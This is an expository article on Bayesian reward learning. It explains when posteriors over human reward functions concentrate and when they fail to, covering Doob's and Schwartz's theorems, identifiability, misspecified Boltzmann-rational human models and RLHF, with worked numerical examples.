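# When Bayesian posteriors over rewards concentrate and when they do not

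## Learning a reward by Bayesian updating, and what it means for the posterior to concentrate

Bayesian reward learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from what they do. It represents those values as a reward function, which assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. The learner starts with a probability distribution over candidate reward functions, observes the person's choices, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Researchers in robotics and machine learning adopted the approach because reward functions are hard to write by hand, and a machine that pursues a slightly wrong one can behave badly.

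Given enough observations, the posterior sometimes concentrates on the person's real values. Whether it does depends on more than the amount of evidence, and most of the theory is about what else it depends on.

### Prior, human model and Bayes' rule

The calculation needs a hypothesis space: the set of reward functions, with their human models, to which the learner gives some prior probability. A human model is the learner's assumption about how probable each human choice is, given a reward function. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee might pick tea every time, or three times in four, or might reach for whichever is nearer. The reward function alone does not settle which, so the human model has to, and it supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

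P(R | choices) = P(choices | R) × P(R) / P(choices)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of reward function R before any evidence. The left-hand side is the posterior, the learner's probability distribution over rewards after the evidence. The denominator is the same for every R and only makes the probabilities add up to one. If the choices are independent given R, the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices, and the posterior after ten choices can serve as the prior for the eleventh.

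One human model dominates the field. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the rationality parameter β times the reward:

P(c | R) = exp(β·R(c)) / Σ exp(β·R(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options.

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so their choices carry no information about the reward. With a negative β, the person favours worse options. In the limit of infinite β, the person always takes the best option, so each choice imposes a hard constraint on the reward, that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every other. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one with the fewest extra assumptions) for a person whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower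 β.

Jeon and colleagues also showed that the formula applies to many kinds of feedback. A demonstration is a choice among all the things the person could have demonstrated. Switching a robot off is a choice of what the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, over what it was about to do. In each case, the formula needs the set of options the person was choosing from. For demonstrations, nobody writes this set down, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may get it wrong. Later work has kept the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, while *MAVRL* (2026) multiplies the likelihoods of several kinds of feedback into a single posterior.

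With only two options, the probability of choosing the first simplifies to 1/(1+exp(−β(R₁−R₂))). For β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which has been widely used in statistics since 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to both doesn't change it, so no number of such comparisons can reveal the absolute level of either reward.

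People also act in sequences, where one step changes what is possible at the next. The standard model of this is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that scales down later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. To apply the Boltzmann model here, most Bayesian methods replace the reward of an option with its optimal Q-value, which is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterward.

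### A running example

A case with two options and one unknown can illustrate most of the theory. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, where the first option's reward exceeds the second's by θ, and picks the first with probability 1/(1+exp(−βθ)). The true values are θ = 1 and β = 1, so the person picks the first option 73.1% of the time.

Suppose the learner knows that β = 1 and considers just two hypotheses, θ = 1 and θ = 0, at even odds. Under θ = 0 the person is indifferent and picks the first option half the time. If the learner sees one choice of the first option, the probability of θ = 1 rises only from 50% to 0.731/(0.731+0.5), or 59.4%. One choice of the second option would lower it only to 35.0%.

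The right measure of how fast such evidence adds up is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. For a person who really picks the first option 73.1% of the time, predicting 50% costs

0.731 × ln(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.5) = 0.278 − 0.167 = 0.111 nats per choice,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The costs add across choices. After 100 of them the evidence favours the truth by a factor of about e^11, or 60,000 to one, and the learner who began at even odds gives θ = 1 a probability of 99.998%. That is the typical figure, and luck moves it a lot: one standard deviation either way covers factors from under a thousand to over five million.

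Values of θ close to the true one are much harder to rule out. Each choice favours the true value over θ = 0.9 by only about 0.001 nats on average, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 after 100 choices and takes some 11,000 choices to reach e^11. With a continuous range of rewards, the posterior therefore narrows gradually, and it makes little sense to ask when the learner becomes certain of the exact value. If the prior is broad, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.23 after 100 choices and 0.023 after 10,000.

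### Four things a posterior can do

A posterior concentrates when it puts nearly all its probability in an ever smaller region, whether or not the truth lies there. A learner is consistent if its posterior concentrates on the true reward as evidence grows without limit. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026), which infers a decision-maker's hidden objective from observed decisions, gives the usual formal version, in which the posterior probability of every open set around the true parameter, however small, tends to 1 with probability one over the data. Its theorem assumes, among other things, that every false parameter would lead to a different best decision than the true parameter would in some situation that actually comes up.

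The posterior distributes a total probability of 1 over the possible values of θ. In the running example, with β known, this probability gathers ever more tightly around the true value, θ = 1, as data accumulate, which is what it means for the posterior to concentrate on the truth.

Now suppose the learner wrongly assumes that β = 2. Only the product βθ enters the choice probability, so a person who picks the first option 73.1% of the time looks like someone with θ = 0.5, and the posterior concentrates on that false value. It is also half as wide as the posterior under the correct β, because a learner that assumes people are more rational infers more from each choice. Such a learner is misspecified, meaning that its hypothesis space does not contain the true combination of reward and human behaviour. It learns the best-fitting reward, the one in the hypothesis space whose predictions have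 the smallest KL divergence from the actual data. Here that divergence is zero, so the learner predicts the choice probabilities exactly even though its estimate of θ is half the true value.

If the learner knows neither θ nor β, its hypotheses form a plane, with one axis for each, instead of a line. The pairs (θ = 1, β = 1), (θ = 0.5, β = 2) and (θ = 4, β = 0.25) all predict the same choice probability, 73.1%, as does every other pair whose product is 1. The posterior concentrates on the curve formed by these pairs, but the distribution along the curve stays as the prior set it, however many choices the learner observes. A reward is identifiable when no other reward in the hypothesis space predicts the same distribution of evidence, so θ is no longer identifiable here. The identified set is the set of all rewards that predict the same distribution of evidence as the true one.

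A posterior can also fail to settle at all. Suppose that the person is indifferent, and that the learner considers only θ = 1 and θ = −1, with β = 1. Each choice of the first option adds one nat to the log-odds for θ = 1, and each choice of the second subtracts one. The log-odds therefore follow a fair random walk, which crosses zero infinitely often. After 10,000 choices they are typically about 100 nats from zero, so the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one value of θ. Sooner or later the log-odds will be as far from zero on the other side, and the posterior will favor the other value just as strongly.

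At any one moment, a posterior concentrated on a false reward can have the same shape as one concentrated on the true reward. The width of a posterior measures how much the evidence has narrowed the possibilities within a given hypothesis space, but it doesn't show whether that hypothesis space was a good one.

### Who keeps such posteriors

These posteriors were first used in inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour in a Markov decision process. Stuart Russell introduced the problem under that name in 1998, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gave it a Bayesian formulation. Ramachandran and Amir argued for a distribution over rewards because behaviour rarely identifies a single reward function. In their example, an expert keeps taking an action that leads at random to one of three states, and a high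 reward at any of the three would explain the choice. They used the Boltzmann likelihood with optimal Q-values and suggested choosing a prior to suit the problem, such as a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, or one that favours rewards near zero when most states do not matter.

Ramachandran and Amir could not compute the posterior exactly, so they sampled from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through reward functions that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. They proved that the sampler converges quickly to the posterior when the prior is uniform over a suitably scaled range of rewards. Whether the posterior concentrates on the true reward is a separate question. They also proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward. An agent can therefore act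 sensibly long before its posterior concentrates, and even if it never does.

Sampling is slow, so recent methods often use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution such as a Gaussian to the posterior by optimisation. A poor fit can misrepresent how certain the posterior is. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested two variational methods in 100 small simulated gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each from a Boltzmann-rational expert. They built 90% credible intervals, ranges to which the posterior gives 90% probability. The true reward of a state fell inside these intervals 90.1% of the time for their new method, 88.8% for a careful sampling method, and 52.1% for AVRIL, a variational method from 2021. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already traced the problem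 to a shortcut in AVRIL, which keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, removing most of the variance. A posterior can therefore look concentrated because of the approximation rather than the evidence. The results near 90% also depend on a simulated expert that behaves as the human model assumes, which real people may not.

In an assistance game, an agent with the same kind of uncertainty acts alongside a person. The two share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a game in a world modelled on Minecraft, where the assistant does not know which of over 10^400 possible houses the person means to build. No computer can apply Bayes' rule to each of these, so a neural network learns from simulated games to predict which type of block belongs at each location, given the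 history of play, and a planner acts on the predictions. The training houses serve as the prior. When the assistant had built a wall too tall and the person broke one block, the assistant inferred the intended height and removed the other extra blocks.

The hardest part was choosing the human model. The team compared eight, using recordings of five people for training and testing. One was a simulated builder that approximates Boltzmann rationality, and it predicted real players very badly. Its cross entropy, the average negative log-probability it gave to each human action, was 12.2 on people building alone, compared with 2.0 for the model they chose, which combines imitation of real players with search. In a study with real participants, the resulting assistant scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.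 These results are decent evidence that a learned belief over a huge space of goals can be useful, but they are also a reason to be wary of the standard Boltzmann likelihood, at least in this setting.

### Why ordinary RLHF is different

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the dominant way of fitting language models to human preferences, but it usually keeps no posterior over rewards. It starts from the same Bradley-Terry comparisons, in which people say which of two responses they prefer. As *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, the standard procedure fits one reward model by maximising the likelihood of those comparisons and uses its predictions as single numbers, ignoring the uncertainty from limited data. In effect, it keeps only the peak of the posterior that a flat prior would give and discards the width. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong,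 Tang and Wang, 2026) adds that such a model stays fixed once training ends.

Most of the exceptions only approximate the posterior. The most common method is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and use their disagreement as a proxy for posterior spread. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses an ensemble to score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, because the exact average over reward hypotheses is intractable. Ensembles are usually small, so the measured spread is very uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error in the variance from five models at about 71%.

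Hong and colleagues train a distribution over the probability that one response beats another. With a uniform prior, the distribution that minimises their training loss has a sharpness of 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of example comparisons in the model's input and λ is a weight the designers choose. This sharpness grows with N whether or not the examples agree. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) is closer to textbook Bayesian updating and includes a lemma on posterior consistency. The lemma assumes that a strongly consistent estimator of the true environment exists, which means it assumes the evidence can identify that environment.

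The main views of the subject differ on how far that assumption holds. The most optimistic view is that, with enough evidence, the posterior will concentrate on the true reward if that reward is in the hypothesis space and is identifiable. Doob's theorem guarantees this for almost every reward that the prior could produce. Others reply that behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined, so the posterior narrows to an identified set and keeps the prior's shape inside it. A third group worries more about false human models, which can make the posterior concentrate on the wrong reward. The most sceptical view is that the theorems show only that an agent is sure, under its own prior, that it will end up at the truth. The disagreement matters in practice because of results such as the off-switch game, in which an agent's uncertainty about the reward gives it a reason to defer, that is, to let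 a human's decision, such as a shutdown command, override its own choice.

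## The view that enough evidence settles the reward

The case for expecting certainty starts from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. It covers Bayesian updating in general and puts no condition on the shape of the prior. Doob gave little more than an outline of a proof, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) fills in the steps.

### Doob's theorem

Suppose that nature draws a parameter θ from the agent's prior and then produces observations X₁, X₂, … independently from a distribution P_θ. In reward learning, θ is the reward function and P_θ is the distribution of choices that the human model predicts for it. The theorem has two assumptions:

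1. Measurability: for every event A, the probability P_θ(A) is a measurable function of θ.
2. Identifiability: if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

The first is a technical condition that lets the agent average P_θ(A) over its prior, and any human model likely to be written down in practice meets it. The second is a substantive assumption that fails even in the running example when β is unknown. The parameters and observations must also come from Borel subsets of complete separable metric spaces, which include numbers, vectors and many spaces of functions.

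The conclusion is that the posterior is consistent at every parameter in some set that has prior probability 1.

The theorem allows exceptions that have prior probability 0. When the prior gives positive probability to each reward on a list of candidates, none of them can be an exception. When the prior is a positive density over finitely many unknown numbers, the exceptions have zero volume, as Miller points out in Doob's defence.

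### How the proof works

The first half of the proof shows that the agent's beliefs converge. For any range of θ, the posterior probabilities the agent assigns to it as evidence comes in form a martingale, which means that the probability the agent expects to assign after the next observation equals the one it assigns now.

In the running example, an agent that gives even odds to θ = 1 and θ = 0 expects a 61.6% chance that the person picks the first option. As before, that choice would raise the probability of θ = 1 to 59.4%, and the other would lower it to 35.0%. The expected probability after the choice is 0.616 × 59.4% + 0.384 × 35.0% = 50%, the agent's starting probability. If the agent had expected the probability to rise, it should have raised it already.

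A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1. If it had a positive chance of swinging forever between values below 0.4 and values above 0.6, a gambler could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 for an unlimited expected profit, which is impossible when every bet is fair. Endless swings therefore have probability 0 under the agent's prior. They did occur in the earlier case of the indifferent person, but that agent considered only θ = 1 and θ = −1, so its prior gave the real person probability 0.

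The second half shows that the limit is the right one. By the law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of every event tends to its true probability, so an infinite record of choices determines P_θ. Under identifiability, only one θ produces that distribution. In the running example with β known, if the person picks the first option a fraction p of the time, then θ = ln(p/(1−p))/β. For p = 0.731 and β = 1, this gives θ ≈ 1.

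An agent with the whole infinite record would therefore know θ. A proof based on this idea needs a measurable function from infinite records to parameters. Most of Miller's work goes into showing that such a function exists, using a deep result due to Lusin, Souslin and Kuratowski.

The posterior probability of a range therefore converges to its probability given the whole record, which is 1 if θ lies in the range and 0 if it doesn't. This convergence fails with probability 0 for each range, so the probability that it fails for any range in a countable collection is also 0, and a countable collection is enough to cover every neighbourhood of the truth.

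An agent with an identifiable model must assign probability 1 to eventually becoming certain of the true reward. Before seeing any choices, the agent with two hypotheses can calculate that after 100 choices it will on average give 98.8% to whichever hypothesis is true, and that this figure tends to 100% as the record grows. If it believes its prior and its human model, it has no reason to worry that its eventual certainty will be misplaced, though an outsider who doubts either of them may have reason to.

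### From almost every reward to every reward

Doob's theorem gives no way to check whether a particular reward is one of the exceptions. Freedman (1963) and Schwartz (1965) later gave conditions under which the posterior is consistent at a specified parameter. In smooth finite-dimensional models, these conditions hold at every parameter value whose neighbourhoods all have positive prior probability (the prior's support).

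Schwartz's theorem gives two conditions under which the posterior probability of a set A of wrong parameters falls to 0 exponentially fast. First, the prior must give positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the true parameter θ*. For each ε > 0, this neighbourhood is the set of parameters whose expected log loss per observation exceeds that of θ* by less than ε nats. Second, some sequence of statistical tests must distinguish θ* from everything in A with error probabilities that go to 0 as observations accumulate.

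The proof in Choi and Ramamoorthi (2008), *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions*, shows clearly what each condition does. It writes the posterior probability of A as a ratio, J_A/J, where J is the integral of the likelihood ratio of θ to θ* over the prior, and J_A is the same integral restricted to A. The KL condition keeps J from shrinking exponentially, because it ensures that the prior puts enough probability on parameters that predict nearly as well as θ*. The tests make J_A shrink exponentially.

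Their proof replaces tests with an equivalent condition on the affinity of two distributions f and g, which is the sum (or integral) of √(f·g) over all outcomes. The affinity equals 1 when the distributions are the same and is smaller when they differ. Affinities multiply across independent observations, so a small difference per choice brings the affinity close to 0 over a long record.

For the running example, let A be all values θ ≤ 0, the hypotheses on which the person does not prefer the first option. Any mixture of these gives the first option a probability of at most 0.5, so its affinity with the true distribution is at most √(0.731 × 0.5) + √(0.269 × 0.5) = 0.971. The expected square root of the numerator is then at most 0.971ⁿ after n choices, which is below 10⁻¹² after 1,000 choices. Any prior that gives positive probability to every interval around 1 meets the KL condition, because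 the KL divergence is at most about 0.001 nats per choice for θ between 0.9 and 1.1, and narrower intervals give smaller bounds.

When a person chooses repeatedly from one fixed, finite set of options, the tests always exist, so the posterior concentrates on the true choice probabilities if the prior puts some probability near them. The remaining step is to infer the reward from those probabilities.

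Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, argue that the main difficulty is in this last step. Ordinary identifiability rules out a second reward that predicts exactly the true behaviour, but it still allows a sequence of rewards that diverges to infinity while its predictions approach the true behaviour. The posterior could drift along such a sequence. Their condition, sequential identifiability, rules this out by requiring that parameters converge to the true parameter whenever their predictions converge to the true distribution. If the prior also puts positive probability on every KL neighbourhood of the true distribution, the posterior is guaranteed to be consistent.

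The older standard, a set of regularity conditions from 1969, followed the reasoning used for maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameter that makes the data most probable. Bariletto and colleagues show that a posterior can be consistent even where maximum likelihood fails. They also prove that, for continuous data, sequential identifiability can fail only if the model contains densities that oscillate more and more often around the true one. A model with only a few parameters would contain such densities only if someone who already knew the true density had designed them to oscillate around it.

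Logistic choice with known β easily meets this condition. The probability 1/(1+exp(−βθ)) is continuous and strictly increasing in θ, so with β = 1, predictions can approach 73.1% only if θ approaches 1. This is a good part of the case for optimism. The famous examples of posteriors that fail to concentrate on the truth under a correct model mostly involve infinitely many unknowns. Bayesian inference is about as safe as it can be when the learner has the right human model and only a few identifiable reward weights to estimate.

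### Agents who begin with different priors

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962, known as the merging of opinions. It compares two agents who watch the same record. Suppose that every event to which the first agent gives positive probability, including events about the whole infinite record, also gets positive probability from the second. Then, with probability 1 under the first agent's beliefs, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event in the entire future tends to 0 as the record grows.

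Suppose two agents both know that β = 1 and have normal priors for θ with standard deviation 1, but one prior has mean 0 and the other has mean 3. At the start, the probabilities they assign to an event about the person's future choices can differ by as much as 87 percentage points. After 100 typical choices, their posterior means are about 0.95 and 1.10, and the largest difference is about 26 points. After 10,000 choices, it is under 3 points.

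This theorem answers a common complaint about Bayesian methods, that the conclusion depends on an arbitrary prior. Designers who disagree about what people probably want can still expect their systems to make the same predictions eventually, as long as no designer rules out what another thinks possible. But the theorem only covers predictions, so two agents who don't know β will come to agree that the person picks the first option 73.1% of the time and may still disagree about θ forever.

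### When no two choices are alike

Doob's and Schwartz's theorems, as stated so far, assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. Demonstrations rarely meet this assumption, because people face different options on different occasions, often as a result of their own earlier actions.

The first half of Doob's proof still holds, because posterior probabilities form a martingale whether or not the observations are independent. The second half may fail, because an infinite record may no longer reveal the parameter. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that the posterior is consistent for almost every parameter under the prior if and only if, for almost every parameter, infinite records from different parameters fall in non-overlapping sets, so that the record determines θ.

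In one simple case, the posterior does not concentrate even with unlimited data. Each observation equals an unknown slope times a known input xᵢ, plus standard normal noise, and the inputs shrink so fast that the sum of their squares is finite. The data produced by two different slopes then overlap so much that it is impossible to distinguish the slopes with certainty, even from infinitely many observations.

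The same thing happens with choices. Suppose the stakes in the running example shrink, so that the reward difference is θ for the first choice, θ/2 for the second, θ/3 for the third, and so on. The later choices are close to coin flips. The whole infinite series contains less information about θ than two choices at the original stakes, so the posterior stays wide forever, even though the data are endless and the human model is correct.

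The remedy is a continuing supply of informative situations. Choi and Ramamoorthi prove consistency for a straight-line model with an unknown intercept, an unknown slope and noise of unknown distribution. They require only that the noise be symmetric around 0, that its density be continuous and positive at 0, and that infinitely many inputs lie above some positive threshold and infinitely many below the negative of that threshold. The posterior is then consistent for almost every combination of intercept, slope and noise distribution under any prior.

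If numerical ratings rise linearly with the quantity of interest and the person's errors are symmetric around zero, the learner can find the line without knowing the error distribution in advance. The symmetry matters because an error that always pushed ratings upward would look like a higher intercept. A learner therefore doesn't always need a complete model of the person.

### How fast the posterior narrows

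The standard result on how much evidence is enough, which consistency alone leaves mostly open, is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. In a smooth model that contains the truth, with a fixed number of unknowns and independent observations, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose mean is the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ and whose variance is 1/(n·I). Here n is the number of observations and I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the average log-likelihood curves at the true value. The approximation holds in total variation, so the largest error in the posterior probability of any set of parameters tends to 0.

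In the running example with β known, the information per choice is

I = β² × p × (1−p) = 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197.

This gives the posterior standard deviations given earlier, 1/√(100 × 0.197) = 0.226 after 100 choices and 0.0226 after 10,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many choices. The 95% credible interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.44 after 100 choices and 0.044 after 10,000. Over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals will contain the person's actual θ, so someone who does not share the agent's prior can rely on this coverage too.

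The prior does not appear in the formula. Any smooth prior with positive density around θ = 1 leads to the same limit, although a strong one can delay it for a long time. Suppose the agent starts almost sure that the person is indifferent, with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. This prior carries as much weight as roughly 500 choices. After 10,000 choices, the posterior mean is about 0.95, which is about two posterior standard deviations below the true value. After a million choices, the remaining bias is about a fifth of the posterior standard deviation.

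The formula also shows that the learner depends on people's mistakes to estimate the size of a preference. If β were 10 instead of 1, the person would pick the worse option only about 45 times in a million choices, and the posterior for θ after those choices would be more than six times as wide as with β = 1. A perfectly rational person would never pick the worse option, so their choices would reveal which option is better but not by how much.

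Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, replaces the usual smoothness conditions with simpler ones. The log-likelihood must be concave in the parameter for every observation, and the prior density must be log-concave, as normal and uniform densities are. The negative expected log-likelihood must have strictly positive curvature at the true parameter, and the slopes of the log-likelihood must have finite variance.

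Logistic choice with β known meets all of these. The negative log-likelihoods of the two possible choices are ln(1+exp(−βθ)) and ln(1+exp(βθ)), both convex in θ. Their slopes never exceed β in absolute value, and the curvature at the true θ is the 0.197 computed above. The same check works for choices among several options whose rewards are weighted sums of known features, as long as the options differ enough to determine every weight.

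The theorem does not apply when β is also unknown, because the log-likelihood is then not jointly concave in β and θ and is flat along the curve βθ = 1. It may also not apply to demonstrations in a Markov decision process, even when β is known. An optimal Q-value is a maximum over all policies, so it is convex in the reward rather than linear, and the log-likelihood built from it may not be concave. Concentration may still be provable there by other arguments, but not by the easy check for concavity.

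Brunel also covers a true value exactly on the edge of the range the prior allows. Suppose the designer rules out negative θ and the person is indifferent, so the true θ is 0. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution cut off at 0. With a flat prior and evenly split choices, the posterior mean is about 0.16 after 100 choices and 0.016 after 10,000. The learner at first infers a mild preference that does not exist, but the error shrinks with more choices. If the true θ is negative, the model is misspecified and the posterior behaves differently.

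### Consistency theorems for reward learners

Most of the general theory was in place by the 1960s, but Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had no consistency theorem of its own for a long time. The existing theorems for reward learners use Schwartz's argument or a similar one, and each of their assumptions amounts to a claim about how people behave.

The clearest example is *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*. A decision-maker faces situations drawn independently from one distribution. The best decision in each one minimises a convex cost that is linear in some unknown weights, and the learner sees noisy versions of these decisions. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, so the method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1 and learns only the relative weights, such as how much somebody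 cares about time compared with money.

The theorem has four assumptions:

- A1, covariate variation. This is the condition already mentioned, that situations which would expose a wrong set of weights actually come up. Someone who never has to trade time against money will not reveal the trade-off.
- A2, observation model. Different best decisions lead to different distributions of observed behaviour, so a person's errors never blur two intentions into one.
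- A3, regularity at the truth. In almost every situation, a small enough change in the weights around the true ones changes the best decision only slightly, and the KL divergence near the truth has a bound with a finite average. Roughly, people with almost the same goals as this person would act in almost the same way.
- A4, prior support. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights, so the designer has not excluded what the person really wants.

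The set-up also assumes that the likelihood is the real distribution of the person's behaviour, including the distribution of their errors.

In simulations the posterior narrowed as predicted. With linear constraints, the typical angle between a posterior draw and the posterior's mean direction fell from 42.6 degrees after 50 decisions to 3.3 degrees after 1,000, at the lower of two noise levels. With quadratic constraints it fell from 11.0 to 3.7 degrees. The angle at 50 decisions was larger under linear constraints because the best decision is usually a corner of the feasible region, and a range of weights makes the same corner optimal, so it takes many different situations to distinguish those weights. Nominal 95% regions contained the true weights in 93% to 99% of the repetitions. These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. They are not evidence about people,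 because the simulated decision-makers erred exactly as the model assumed.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) say that their method, *KD-BIRL*, gives the first guarantee of posterior contraction for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. It replaces the Boltzmann-rational model of the human with one estimated from training demonstrations by agents whose rewards are already known. Such demonstrations might come from a doctor's notes that record the goal of a treatment next to the treatment itself. The method estimates how probable each action is under a given reward by kernel density estimation, a weighted average in which the most similar training examples count most.

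They first prove that this estimate converges to the true likelihood as the training set grows. This requires that the true likelihood and the prior are smooth enough, the smoothing narrows at a suitable rate, and the training rewards cover the space of possible rewards. If the set of rewards is also compact and the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, the posterior concentrates as both the training set and the number of demonstrations from the new person grow without limit.

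The posterior concentrates on an equivalence class of rewards, which is another name for the identified set. The theorem therefore doesn't require identifiability, but its guarantee is weaker. For example, in one experiment on a five-by-five grid with a reward in one corner, the posterior mean correctly directed an agent to that corner but assigned wrong rewards to some of the other squares.

Applied to people, the theorem requires that the new person turn goals into actions in the same way as the people in the training set. It also requires training rewards throughout the reward space, while the experiments used two to four. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, the method still generally matched or beat the variational method AVRIL when there were fewer than 1,000 new demonstrations. This result is encouraging for small data sets, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which covers only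 the limit of infinite data.

The consistency lemma in the 2025 work on information-directed sampling assumes that a consistent estimator exists. For people, this means that some procedure could recover their preferences given enough of the available kind of feedback. Choi and Ramamoorthi prove that posterior consistency for almost every parameter is equivalent to the record determining the parameter, so the lemma's assumption is very close to its conclusion. The lemma is still useful because it shows that Bayesian updating will recover the preferences if any procedure can, but it gives no reason to think that human feedback contains enough information to do so.

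### What must hold

Nobody disputes the theorems, so whether the view is right depends on whether its assumptions about people hold. For a reward with finitely many unknowns, it makes five such assumptions, leaving aside technical regularity conditions. The last column of the table shows what happens in the running example when one of them fails, with θ = 1 and β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Condition | As a claim about people | If it fails |
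|---|---|---|
| The human model is correct | People make mistakes in the pattern that the learner assumes | A learner that assumes β = 2 settles on θ = 0.5 |
| The reward is identifiable | No other reward would lead the person to behave in the same way | With β unknown, the learner finds only the product βθ |
| The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth | The designer has not ruled out what the person values | A prior confined to θ ≥ 2 piles up at θ = 2 |
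| The reward stays fixed | The person wants the same thing throughout | If θ alternates between 0 and 2, the learner settles on 0.80, although the average is 1 |
| Informative evidence keeps coming | The person goes on facing choices that would separate rival rewards | With stakes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the posterior stays wide forever |

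## The view that behaviour leaves part of the reward undetermined

Doob's theorem requires identifiability, which reward learning problems often lack. Researchers who stress this point accept the consistency theorems but expect the posterior to narrow only to the identified set. A short derivation from Bayes' rule shows how the posterior behaves within that set.

### Where the posterior stops

Suppose that the evidence depends on θ only through some quantity ψ. In the running example with β unknown, ψ is the product βθ, because that product alone fixes how often the person picks the first option. Once ψ is given, θ makes no further difference to the probability of any record of choices, so P(data | θ, ψ) = P(data | ψ). By Bayes' rule, it follows that

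p(θ | ψ, data) = p(θ | ψ).

The learner doesn't know ψ, so it averages over its posterior for ψ:

p(θ | data) = ∫ p(θ | ψ) · p(ψ | data) dψ.

The data affect only p(ψ | data). The other factor, p(θ | ψ), is the conditional prior, the distribution the learner assigned to θ for each value of ψ before seeing any data. As choices accumulate, p(ψ | data) concentrates at the true ψ, and the posterior for θ converges to the conditional prior for that value and stays there.

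*Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) gives the general form of this result, which builds on work from the early 1970s. Doob's theorem still holds for ψ, so the open question is how much ψ contains of what a person values.

Let β be 0.5, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let θ have an independent standard normal prior. The person picks the first option 73.1% of the time, so the learner eventually knows that βθ = 1, which means θ is 2, 1 or 0.5 respectively. The weight of each possibility is the prior density of βθ at 1 for that value of β, which is φ(θ)/β, where φ is the standard normal density. We divide by β because a given range of βθ corresponds to a narrower range of θ when β is larger, and a narrower range has less prior probability.

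| β | θ | φ(θ)/β | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.108 | 20.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.242 | 46.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.176 | 33.5% |

After 10,000 choices, the posterior consists of three narrow spikes at these values of θ. Another million choices would narrow the spikes further without moving any probability between them. The posterior standard deviation of θ stays near 0.54, but it would keep falling towards zero if β were known.

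The choices raised the probability of β = 1 from 33.3% to 46.0%, but only by revealing βθ. A standard normal prior makes θ = 2 fairly unlikely, which counts against β = 0.5. Once βθ is known, further choices provide no more information about β. A designer who had started with 80% on β = 1 and 10% on each alternative would end up with 87.2% on β = 1, 4.9% on β = 0.5 and 7.9% on the other alternative. The gap between the two designers is permanent, because their opinions merge only about predictions.

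Now let β be 1 or −1, with prior probabilities of 99% and 1%. A person who had misread the labels on the two options would act as if β were −1. Any record of choices fits θ with β = 1 and −θ with β = −1 equally well, and the normal prior gives θ and −θ the same density. The probability that the person wants the opposite of what they choose therefore stays at 1%, no matter which choices the learner observes or how many.

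The learner's prior beliefs about what people like can shift that figure. If the prior for θ has mean 1 instead of 0, so that the learner expects people to like the first option, the probability of β = −1 falls to 0.14% for a person who picks that option 73.1% of the time and rises to 6.9% for a person who picks it 26.9% of the time. In both cases, observing more choices then leaves the probability unchanged.

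### Certainty about a set

When β can take any value in a range, the identified set is a range too. Suppose β lies between 0.5 and 2, with a prior that is uniform in log β. If βθ = 1, then θ also lies between 0.5 and 2, and the posterior tends to the standard normal density cut off at those two points.

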